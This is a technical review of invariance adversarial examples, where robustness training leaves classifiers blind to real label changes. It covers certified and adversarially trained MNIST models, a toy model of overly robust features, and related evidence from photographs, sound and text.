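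Binary-ABS may also be too robust by the ℓ0 measure. Schott and colleagues' best attacks had to change a median of 36 pixels to fool it, while the automated invariance attack changed a median of 25 to turn the image into a different digit. The comparison is rough because the median of 25 counts only successful attempts, and a stronger attack on Binary-ABS might need fewer than 36 pixels.

The undefended network did poorly too, giving the new label for only about 7 of 21 digits at 0.3. It did better at 0.4, probably because larger changes are more likely to alter a model's answer. Ordinary training therefore doesn't make a network respond to every change that people notice, and the table doesn't show that the defences caused all of the defended models' failures.

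The gap between the undefended and defended models also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In Jacobsen and colleagues' version, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images. On the ℓ0 images, it did slightly worse than ABS and the ℓ∞-trained model, and on the ℓ∞ images it did no better than any defended model. The five defended models have the same ℓ0 scores in both papers, so the later paper probably used a different baseline network on the same images. At 0.3, the undefended model leads the ℓ∞-trained one by only about seven images.

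Agreement with people also doesn't fall consistently as robustness rises. When attacks could change 25 pixels, Binary-ABS kept the original label on 63% of test digits, the sparse Fourier model on 45%, ABS on 43% and the ℓ2-trained model on 40%. Although Binary-ABS was the most robust, the sparse Fourier and ℓ2-trained models agreed with people less often on the ℓ0 invariance examples. The ℓ∞-trained model kept the original label on none of the digits under the 25-pixel attack, yet it agreed with people on fewer of the ℓ0 invariance examples than the undefended network did. These models differ in architecture as well as training, so a cleaner test has to vary only the amount of robustness training.

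### Training at larger radii

Tramèr and colleagues ran such a test by adversarially training a series of networks with the same architecture at ℓ∞ bounds from 0 to 0.4. The usual measure of robustness, accuracy on the original labels under a PGD attack, rose sharply once the training bound was as large as the attack's:

| Training bound | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 6% | 92% | 93% |
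| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 90% |

On the ℓ∞ images whose label had changed, networks trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often. Even networks trained at bounds below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network. The network trained at 0.2 had almost no robustness to PGD at 0.3, but it still missed more of the label changes at 0.3 and 0.4 than the undefended network did.

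A second series of networks gave a similar result for the ℓ0 images. These networks were trained against perturbations with a limited total change (ℓ1), as a stand-in for ℓ0. Raising the ℓ1 bound from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy against 25-pixel changes from 41% to 65%, while agreement with people fell.

This is better evidence that robustness training itself reduces agreement than the comparison of six different models was. It also suggests that models make mistakes beyond the ones that a large training ball forces. Training at 0.1 does not require a network to keep the same answer when a new stroke appears at 0.3, but the network often seems to do so anyway, perhaps because a network that has learned to discount very faint ink also discounts somewhat brighter ink.

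The sweep covers one architecture and reuses the same few dozen altered digits, so small differences between neighbouring bounds mean little. Other training choices also affect the results. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training digits made the defended network agree with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network did.

### What the certificate guaranteed

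The certified model came from Zhang and colleagues, whose method builds on interval bound propagation. This technique tracks the range each number inside a network can take as the pixels vary within the norm ball. Suppose a network computes 2a − b from a white pixel a and a black pixel b. At a bound of 0.4, a can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1 and b from 0 to 0.4, so 2a − b is between 0.8 and 2. The method repeats this calculation layer by layer until it reaches the differences between the class scores. If the test label's score is guaranteed to exceed every other score, no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

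The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so a failed proof doesn't mean an attack exists. Zhang and colleagues made the ranges tighter during training by adding a second type of bound, and trained the network to make the proofs succeed. Their best model at 0.4 misclassified 2.17% of unaltered test digits. PGD raised its error rate to 9.47%, and the proof failed on 12.06% of the digits. By the usual measure, its robust accuracy is therefore between 87.9% and 90.5%.

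Tramèr and colleagues ran the pre-trained model on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those whose label had not changed. It gave the original test label for 96% of them but matched people's labels on only 63%. (Their introduction gives the second figure as 60%.)

A model that always gave the old label would also score 63%, because people assigned a new label to 37 of the 100 digits. The actual model departed from the old label only four times. To still score 63%, it must have made one error on an unchanged digit for every change it followed correctly, so it followed at most two of the 37 changes correctly. If the correct score is 60%, it followed none correctly.

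The hand-made digits fit the same pattern. People gave new labels to 88% of them, and the certified model agreed with people only on the other 12%. A model that always gave the old label would score exactly 12%, so random guessing is an unlikely explanation. Tramèr and colleagues correctly describe the score as no better than chance.

The certificate makes most of these errors unavoidable. It guarantees the old label throughout the ball for at least 87% of test digits, and judging by the hand-made set, about 88% of those balls contain a digit of another class. If so, at least 75% of test digits have an invariance adversarial example within 0.4. At the usual bound of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues' proofs cover 93% of test digits and the hand-made label changes cover 26%, so the two overlap on at least 19%, although this estimate rests on only 13 changed digits.

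The proof is still mathematically correct. For the digits it covers, it rules out every sensitivity adversarial example at 0.4 in which people would still see the original digit. It also covers every smaller ball around those digits, where label changes should be rarer. But its 87% can't be read as the share of test digits that the model classifies correctly everywhere within 0.4.

### Repeating the experiment

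*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* partly replicates the study by Tramèr and colleagues. A newly trained network agreed with people on 80.0% of that study's hand-made images before adversarial training and 57.9% afterwards. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study with newly altered digits, several defended models and new labellers.

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, ran the automated attack on every MNIST digit but reported no human labels. Their adversarially trained baseline scored 85.67% on the altered images, but they don't say whether the original or the new label counted as correct. Their own method trains a network to treat each altered digit as belonging to its original class, which suggests that they used the original label.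 If so, a high score could mean that the model was ignoring real changes.

Tramèr and colleagues' attack doesn't use the model's gradients to search for the label changes that a particular classifier is most likely to miss, so their results probably understate how often each model can fail. Balasubramanian and colleagues' later method does use gradients, but it isn't confined to a norm ball, so it doesn't measure how many label changes a model misses within a benchmark's bound.

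## Why do overly robust models still pass ordinary tests?

The certified MNIST model missed the change of meaning in nearly every redrawn digit and kept the old label, yet it classifies 97.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Its accuracy stays high because the test set contains almost no images of the kind the model gets wrong, and because the data lets the model predict labels without responding to everything people see.

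### Room between the classes

A model that is perfectly robust on its training set gives each training image's label to every point in a ball of radius ε around that image. If two images of different classes are 2ε apart or less, their balls overlap, and the model would have to give the midpoint both labels. Perfect robustness on the training set therefore requires a gap of more than 2ε between classes. Tramèr and colleagues state a weaker condition, a gap of more than ε, which only keeps each training image out of the other's ball. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) states the stricter condition for whole classes, which must stay apart even after each one expands by ε.

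If the true label can change within ε, the training set can meet this condition only by leaving out the images in between. MNIST probably leaves these out. Tramèr and colleagues note that its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large version might not contain the digits they altered.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the gaps in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes, grouped into nine). The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes.

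| Dataset | Within the training set | Between test and training sets | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

These figures exclude a few bad examples, such as an SVHN image that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Every remaining gap is more than twice the attack bound.

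The MNIST bound here is lower than the usual 0.3, but the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 would not overlap either. At 0.4, where the certified model has its guarantee, the balls around that pair do overlap. Such overlaps must be uncommon, because the average distance from a training digit to the nearest one of another class is 0.990 and the largest possible distance is 1. At most about 5% of the digits can therefore have a neighbour of another class within 0.8, which is twice the radius.

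### A classifier that is robust by construction

Yang and colleagues prove that a gap of 2r between classes is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at radius r. Their classifier assigns each input the class of its nearest example.

For instance, if we change a CIFAR-10 training image of a cat by 0.1, the result is within 0.1 of the original and at least 0.212 − 0.1 = 0.112 from every training image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The same reasoning works at any radius below 0.106, or about 27/255.

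The theorem doesn't establish whether a neural network can learn such a classifier, so Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images too. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% accuracy on clean test images and 99.99% under attack at 8/255. This shows that a standard network can give a constant answer around nearly every image, though it isn't a valid benchmark result because the network was trained on the test images. An adversarially trained network without access to the test images resisted attack on 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly, rather than from the task.

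### What the gaps leave open

Their proof covers only the labels of the images in the dataset, and the constructed classifier ignores the true labels of the points around them. On MNIST, this classifier would keep the original label of every training digit out to a distance of 0.368. People already see a different digit in 26% of the hand-edited images at a distance of 0.3, so the classifier would have many invariance adversarial examples.

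The guaranteed radius of 27/255 on CIFAR-10 is also too large to be safe. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (2020) shows attacked CIFAR-10 images at several bounds. At 32/255 a ship has turned into an aeroplane, and at 16/255 many pictures are ambiguous. At 8/255 the original labels still fit the examples shown, although some pictures look mixed. The researchers judged these few images themselves, but their judgments match the results of the larger human studies.

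Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that we can infer little about meaning from a gap between classes. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, twice the gap needed for robustness at 8/255. The theorem would therefore give a perfectly robust classifier for these meaningless labels too. The images are so thinly spread through a space of 3,072 dimensions that, under almost any labelling, the balls around images with different labels don't overlap.

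Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not the distributions the data came from. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, consider distributions whose classes meet at a boundary. A cat image close to that boundary has dog images within ε of it. If each image's label is applied to its whole ε-ball, some images therefore get both labels, even if the original labels were unambiguous. Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10.

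That estimate depends on a smoothed model of the image distribution, which fills in the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured. It also looks too low, since the network by Bartoldson and colleagues keeps the test label on 73.71% of images under attack at 8/255, although its true robust accuracy may be lower because an attack can only overestimate it. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, instead blame the usual definition of robust error, which assumes that the correct label never changes inside the ball.

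Yang and colleagues may still be right about most CIFAR-10 images, because most seem to keep their label within the usual perturbation bound. Their measurements explain how an overly robust model can fit its training data, but not why it also classifies new images correctly.

### A model of overly robust features

The certified MNIST model does well on digits it never saw in training. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the data contain overly robust features, which predict the label and survive large perturbations but don't define what people see. Ordinary networks use the opposite kind of feature, fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) had shown that these patterns are predictive too. A network trained on images altered to keep only the features used by a non-robust model had good accuracy on ordinary test images but almost no robustness.

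To show how one dataset can contain both kinds, Tramèr and colleagues adapted the model of strong and weak features by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input belongs to a class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has d + 2 features:

- x₁ equals z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁, so this feature alone defines the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.
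- The other d features are weak. Each comes from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The number k describes how messy the data are. In the world at large it might be 100. The people who assemble a dataset discard odd inputs and standardise the rest, which lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, cleaning has the following effect on how often the sign of each feature matches the true label:

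| Feature | Before cleaning (k = 100) | After cleaning (k = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ | 50.5% | 95.5% |
| One weak feature | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| Average of all weak features | 54% | 83% |

Before cleaning, x₂ is nearly useless for predicting the label. Afterwards it predicts the label very well in both the training and test sets, because both went through the same cleaning.

The last part of the setup is label noise: labellers make mistakes, so the recorded label is wrong with a small probability δ. Tramèr and colleagues added this noise so that a classifier couldn't be perfect using x₁ alone, but as they define it, the noise gives the classifier no reason to use the other features. The mistakes are random, so x₂ and the weak features can't help predict them. The sign of x₁ is still the best guess of the label, and it withstands any perturbation smaller than 0.5.

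Their result about the most accurate classifier therefore needs correcting. It holds if x₂ and the weak features follow the recorded label instead of the true one, as they might if those features influenced the labellers. Tsipras and colleagues' original model has this property, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) gives an example in which the strong feature is right 95% of the time. A classifier can then reach 99% accuracy only by also using the weak features, and its accuracy under attack is then at most 19%.

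### The most accurate classifier

Take the repaired model with δ = 1%. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by the evidence it provides, and answers +1 if the following score is positive:

score = 9.19 x₁ + 3.04 x₂ + 0.0182 (x₃ + … + x₁₀₀₀₂)

For a typical input with the label +1, x₁ contributes 4.60, x₂ contributes 3.04, and the weak features together contribute 1.82, for a total of 9.46. This classifier matches the recorded label 99.4% of the time, compared with 99% for x₁ alone.

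An attacker now lowers every weak feature by 0.1. Their sum falls by 1,000, so the score falls by 18.2, to about −8.7. Random variation in the score has a standard deviation of only 1.9, so the attack almost always succeeds. The true label hasn't changed, because x₁ is still positive. The 0.1 shift is also small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of about 1.05.

The perturbation needed is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of weak features. With a million weak features, the attacker would have to change each one by only 0.01. Adversarial training is meant to correct this excessive sensitivity.

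### The most robust classifier

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ matches the recorded label 95.5% of the time. x₂ is always +1 or −1, so a perturbation of 0.99 can't change its sign, and the classifier's robust accuracy at that bound is also 95.5%. Tramèr and colleagues prove a general version, in which robust accuracy is at least 1 − α/2, or 95% here. Their proof overlooks the label noise, which would lower the figure to 94.5% in their original set-up, a problem the repaired model doesn't have.

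The true label is much less robust, because x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero. Suppose an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1. Lowering both by 0.51 gives −0.01 and 0.49, which changes the true label to −1, but the classifier still predicts +1. An attacker can do this to every input that the classifier gets right.

| Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
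| All | 99.4% | about 0% | 0% |
| x₁ only | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| x₂ only | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

At a bound of 0.99, the classifier based on x₂ scores far higher on the usual measure than the one that always agrees with the oracle, which scores 0%. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't expose the problem either, since the x₂ classifier gets a respectable 95.5%. On uncleaned data, it would be right about half the time.

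The model does not explain why MNIST networks trained at bounds below 0.1 lose agreement with people. In the model, x₁ is a better choice than x₂ at any bound below 0.5, so robustness training should bring the classifier into agreement with the oracle.

### Bright pixels and the digit 8

The argument also assumes that real datasets contain a feature like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example for MNIST. In handwriting generally, this count should be weak evidence of whether a digit is an 8, since it also depends on the pen and the size of the writing. MNIST digits are much more uniform, and an 8 has two closed loops, so a high count is fairly good evidence for an 8.

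Noise of 0.4 barely changes the count, because it can't push a black or white pixel past 0.5. Drawing a different digit within the same limit also barely changes the count, even though people can see the new strokes.

Tramèr and colleagues don't report how well the count predicts the label, and the count alone couldn't distinguish ten digits. A stronger example is the full pattern of pixels above and below 0.5, which the rounding classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues uses. Nobody has shown which features the certified model relies on, though it must use some that predict the test labels and withstand noise of 0.4.

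### Putting variety back

If a dataset is too uniform, adding variety should make its shortcuts less useful. In the simple model, a trainer could replace x₂ and the weak features with random values, leaving x₁ as the only useful feature. No classifier could then exceed 50% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.99, so training would fail and show that the radius was too large.

Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained on the most damaging result. They tested every allowed combination with 100 steps of PGD. At bounds of 0.25 and above, training worked only if they started at 0.2 and raised the bound gradually.

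Training a network to resist both kinds of change became harder as the bound grew. On digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.4, networks trained with the added variety agreed with people more often than those trained without it. But networks trained at large bounds still did worse than the undefended one.

The difficulty at large bounds fits the theory but could have another cause. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that in a similar simple task, robustness to ℓ∞ noise and robustness to rotations and shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. The classifier needs one strong feature to withstand the noise, but shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can move that feature to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the weak features. This conflict arises even if no true label changes.

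The improved agreement with people is more direct evidence. But the invariance attack used rotated and shifted digits to find its targets, so the benefit may not extend to label changes made in other ways.

### Has anyone tested this on photographs?

No experiment seems to have tested the whole mechanism on natural images. Such a test would identify an overly robust feature, change the true label within the norm ball, and check whether the model follows the feature. The closest work is *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022), which studied whether adversarial training makes models rely on features that merely accompany the correct answer, such as the background of a photograph.

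They first analysed a linear model with "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" ones, which are only correlated with it. With ℓ∞ training, the model relied on the spurious features only when their scale was larger than that of the core features. This matches the model by Tramèr and colleagues, in which x₂ is twice as large as x₁. With ℓ1 or ℓ2 training, the model relied on spurious features at any scale, because using more features forces the attacker to spread a limited budget across them.

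Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. In one test, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

The robust networks also did worse on ObjectNet than their ImageNet accuracy would predict. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took in their homes, with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The networks showed no such extra drop in accuracy on images with added noise or blur, which keep their usual backgrounds. A shortcut that works only in a dataset with typical backgrounds and viewpoints would produce this pattern.

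Their last experiment comes closest to adding an x₂ on purpose. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually slightly redder and the other five slightly greener. As the tint became more reliable, accuracy under attack rose on test images tinted in the same way, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. A cue unrelated to the pictured object had therefore raised the robustness score. None of these tests changed the object within the norm ball, so they support only the part of the theory about irrelevant features.

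*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of robust networks. It generated images that differ from a photograph in their details but produce a similar response in a network, and asked people to sort them into 12 classes. People recognised the images made with robust ImageNet networks significantly more often than those made with ordinary ones. The changes that robust networks don't respond to therefore seem, on the whole, to matter less to people than those that ordinary networks don't respond to. But the test looked for large changes that leave a network's response largely unchanged, so a network could do well on it and still fail to detect that a small object had been swapped within its norm ball.

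## Does the problem extend beyond handwritten digits?

The problem probably extends beyond handwritten digits, but the evidence for photographs is indirect. Nobody seems to have altered an ordinary photograph within the usual bounds so that people agree on a new class, and then shown that a robust model keeps the old one. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images found by Bartoldson and colleagues come close, since their meaning changed within 8/255, but the model's answer changed too. Other studies show robust networks ignoring much larger changes, or disagreeing with people about images that are not restricted to a norm ball. The evidence is more direct for text and graphs, where the true label is easier to change or compute.

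### How large an object can a perturbation replace?

The swap of a goldfinch for a pineapple led Tramèr and colleagues to expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects. How small the object has to be follows from the norm. Changing every colour value in a square of s by s pixels by an amount c has an ℓ2 size of c · s · √3. If c is a quarter of the full range, the sizes are:

| ℓ2 distance | Where it comes from | Side of the square |
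|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | RobustBench's ℓ2 bound for CIFAR-10 | 1 pixel |
| 3 | Training bound of several robust ImageNet networks | 7 pixels |
| 19 | Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple | 44 pixels |

A square 7 pixels wide covers about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, and few ImageNet photographs get their label from anything that small. A faint object is easier to remove, because with a contrast c of 5% of the range, an ℓ2 distance of 3 covers a square 35 pixels wide. But this would usually erase the object without putting anything recognisable in its place. An ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 is stricter, because no pixel value can change by more than 4 levels, however small the object.

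In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the trade-off was not yet apparent on ImageNet because no model there had more than negligible robustness. Now Swin-L, a transformer tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, keeps 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. But the small-object argument is weak at that bound.

CIFAR-10 may be a better place to look for the problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite two defences, one by Shaeiri and colleagues and one by Panda and colleagues, that aim for robustness at 32/255, four times the usual bound. Perturbations of that size can turn an image of a ship into one of an aeroplane, so these models are the most likely to share the certified MNIST model's fault. Tramèr and colleagues say only that the models may already be too invariant, and did not test them on relabelled images.

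### A cat under a shower-curtain pattern

A pattern can cover a whole image even under a tight ℓ∞ bound. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) made such patterns with formulas that graphics software uses to generate textures. One such pattern, Perlin noise, varies smoothly across the image. Passing it through a sine function produces distinct bands, and four settings control the pattern's appearance.

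They limited the patterns to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet bound. In their opening example, a pattern laid over an image of a tabby cat changed a classifier's answer to "shower curtain". Tramèr and colleagues cite this as a change of meaning within an ℓ∞ ball, since the cat now looks like a print on a shower curtain and ImageNet has a class for shower curtains. Random noise of the same size has no such meaning.

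That reading is doubtful. Co and colleagues treat the picture as still showing a cat, and use the bound as a stand-in for an unchanged label. Neither team reports asking people what they saw. The classifier's own scores don't settle it either:

| Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower curtain | not in the top five | 24% |
| Tabby | 71% | 16% |
| Tiger cat | 22% | 12% |
| Egyptian cat | 5% | 8% |

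The three cat classes still add up to about 35%, more than the shower curtain class. Even if everyone saw a curtain, the image would not be an invariance adversarial example for this classifier, because the classifier changed its label. It would be one only for a robust model that still labeled the image "tabby".

The example suggests that label changes on ImageNet might be easiest to produce with the classes that people recognise largely by their texture. Perlin patterns often pushed classifiers towards "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". With a pattern of another type, Gabor noise, one network classified 38% of the disrupted images as "window screen". But about 80% of the Perlin patterns pushed no more than a tenth of the images towards any single class, so most of them probably don't work by looking like something in particular.

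### Finding changes that a robust network misses

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network trained at a small bound could automate the search on photographs. Such networks produce recognisable perturbations, as Tsipras and colleagues showed with their interpolations between classes. Researchers could use one network to create the change, ask people to confirm it, and test whether other networks' predictions change too.

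One difficulty with this plan is that robust ImageNet networks still seem too sensitive to perturbations of this type, rather than too invariant. Gaziv and colleagues made perturbations with one robust network and tested them on people and on a second copy of the network. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as to change the second network's, so by the time people see a new class, that network has usually changed its answer already. The plan might work better against a network trained at a much larger bound.

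Balasubramanian and colleagues avoid the difficulty by moving only in directions that leave the network's confidence unchanged, as in their path from a goose to a Scottish terrier. They also measured how wide these regions of constant confidence are by blending each source photograph with two of the images their algorithm had produced and averaging the network's confidence in the source class across these three-image blends.

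| Network | Confidence on source photographs | Average over the blends |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 99% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 88% | 83% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 85% | 68% |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 76% | 59% |

Adversarial training made the ResNet-50's confidence far more uniform across the blends. It made almost no difference for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, after adjusting for lower starting confidence, since both versions kept about 80% of their starting confidence. The ResNet-50 result supports the idea that adversarial training increases invariance, but an effect in one of two architectures is weak evidence for a general rule.

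These images also lie far outside the training bound. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart in ℓ2, and a bound of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 6.1. Within that bound, a straight-line blend from the goose to the terrier could be at most 5% terrier, and anyone would still call it a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not ask people to label the images, but the final ones look so much like their targets that the labels are hardly in doubt.

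### Images that become unrecognisable

A network can also keep its prediction when an image is heavily distorted. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by setting a minimum distance from the original image instead of a maximum. Each step adjusts the image to make the network more confident in the correct class. If the result is too close to the original, the attack moves it back out to the minimum distance.

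The attack worked almost every time, and the network's confidence stayed near 100%. Borji then showed five people CIFAR-10 images altered either by the attack or by random noise of the same size. For each image, they could choose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell".

| ℓ2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
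| "Cannot tell", attacked images | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

This small pilot is more informative than most because it offered a "cannot tell" option. For the 35 judgements of attacked images at the two largest distances, the percentages work out to 3 correct answers, 28 of "cannot tell" and 4 that named another class. Most of these images therefore belong in the oracle's garbage class, which the definition by Tramèr and colleagues excludes. The network's fault here is that it confidently labels images that have no label, which is different from missing a new label.

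People did as well on images perturbed by an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 as on clean images. That distance is five times RobustBench's ℓ2 bound for CIFAR-10, so the experiment gives no evidence that perturbations within the usual bounds change an image's meaning.

Adversarial training didn't help. An adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under PGD was fooled every time at the largest distance. The undefended network was too, so this test couldn't show whether adversarial training made the problem worse. Borji also found that detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector based on internal features flagged all of them until the attack took the detector into account.

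Most of the model metamers of Feather and colleagues are also of this kind. For images matched at the late stages of ordinary networks, the researchers found no reliable pattern in the classes people chose. If the images had shown some other object, people should have tended to agree on it.

Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with sound, using two networks trained to recognise spoken words. They adjusted noise until a network responded to it as it did to a two-second speech clip, then asked people to pick the word they heard from a list of 793. People recognised far fewer words when the sounds were matched at late stages of the network, and these sounds mostly resembled noise. Adversarial training generally made the sounds easier to recognise, as it had with the images, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not.

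However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network, and found that one had much more recognisable metamers than the other, although the two were about equally robust. Among robust networks, a higher robustness score is therefore only weak evidence that a network ignores the same things people do.

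### Why can robust features be less invariant?

Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, even though it made digit classifiers worse at following real changes. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had reported a similar improvement in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They found that the internal features of robust networks are approximately invertible, which means that an image can be roughly reconstructed from its features. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this makes it hard to find two inputs that people label differently but that produce nearly the same class scores in a robust network. Such pairs are common in ordinary networks.

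The two findings are compatible because a change to an image can affect a network without changing its predicted label. Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 10 for "3" and 1 for "5". Someone adds strokes that turn the digit into a 5, and the scores become 6 and 5. The strokes changed both scores substantially, but the predicted label is still "3". The image is an invariance adversarial example if invariance is measured by the predicted label, but not if it is measured by the network's features.

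Training for robustness in a norm ball requires the original class to keep the highest score, but the scores themselves can change. A robust network can therefore give the two digits the same label even though its features distinguish them. The same distinction applies to the goose and the terrier, because Balasubramanian and colleagues held only the confidence in "goose" steady and let the rest of the network's activations change.

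The advantage of robust features also depends on how researchers test for it. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, the 25 participants recognised images made with an ℓ2-trained network more easily than those made with an ordinary one. The gap was widest when the images had to differ from the original photograph in their raw pixels, and it shrank when they had to differ at deeper stages of the network. Images made with an ℓ∞-trained network did not become harder to recognise at deeper stages, but researchers tested those only on other networks, not on people.

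### Images on which robust networks disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared the answers of robust networks with those of people. The researchers took four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For example, the first network's target class might be "lion" and the second's "race car". A search algorithm adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, until each network gave its target class.

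The experiment used 1,008 images, three for each combination of a pair of networks and an ordered pair of target classes. Four networks gave six pairs, and eight classes gave 56 ordered pairs. Each image received judgments from ten of the 60 participants, who chose between its two target classes with no time limit.

On images that targeted them, the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These scores are less dramatic than they look because the design largely produces them. Whichever class a person picks, exactly one of the two networks targeted by the image has given the same answer, so the four scores must average 50%.

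One network could still have scored much higher than the others. When the researchers simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the others, but they don't measure how often these networks disagree with people in general.

A fairer test used 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less often than two people agreed with each other (81.3%). That gap is substantial, since guessing would give 50%. The best network reached 73.2%. The networks' accuracy under attack was not significantly associated with their agreement with people.

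None of the 1,008 images is an invariance adversarial example in the bounded sense. A generator produced them, so there is no original photograph whose label has changed and no norm ball in which the networks had been trained to give a constant answer. The researchers say that the results do not indicate a failure of robustness within the training bound. The study does show, however, that a network can do well on the benchmark and still place the boundaries between classes differently from people.

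The new study can't show that robustness training caused the disagreement, because all 21 networks had received it. Ordinary networks might do worse. In an earlier study on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) made images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable. The new study's generator mostly avoided making unrecognisable images, since people agreed well on what they saw, though they had only two classes to choose from.

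### One word can change the label

In text, changing a single word can change the correct label. Suppose a model must decide whether "Two children are playing indoors" implies "The children are inside". It does, but replacing "inside" with "outside" makes the second sentence contradict the first. If distance is the number of changed words, the label changes at a distance of 1, and any smaller ball contains only the original sentence.

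Researchers usually limit attacks on text to swaps from a list of similar words, which helps preserve the meaning. But the lists often come from word vectors, which put words close together if they appear in similar contexts, as opposites such as "inside" and "outside" often do. A list can also contain swaps that are harmless one at a time but change the meaning in combination. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five alternatives, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. That is too many to check by hand, so adversarial training gives every version the original label.

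Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model "fickle" if a small change alters its answer but not the true label, and "obstinate" if a small change alters the true label but not its answer. These errors correspond to sensitivity and invariance adversarial examples. They tested models on inference problems like the one above and on deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Standard adversarial training made models less fickle but could make them more obstinate. This is the closest parallel to the MNIST results outside images, because it concerns the effect of adversarial training and the changed inputs have a clear new label.

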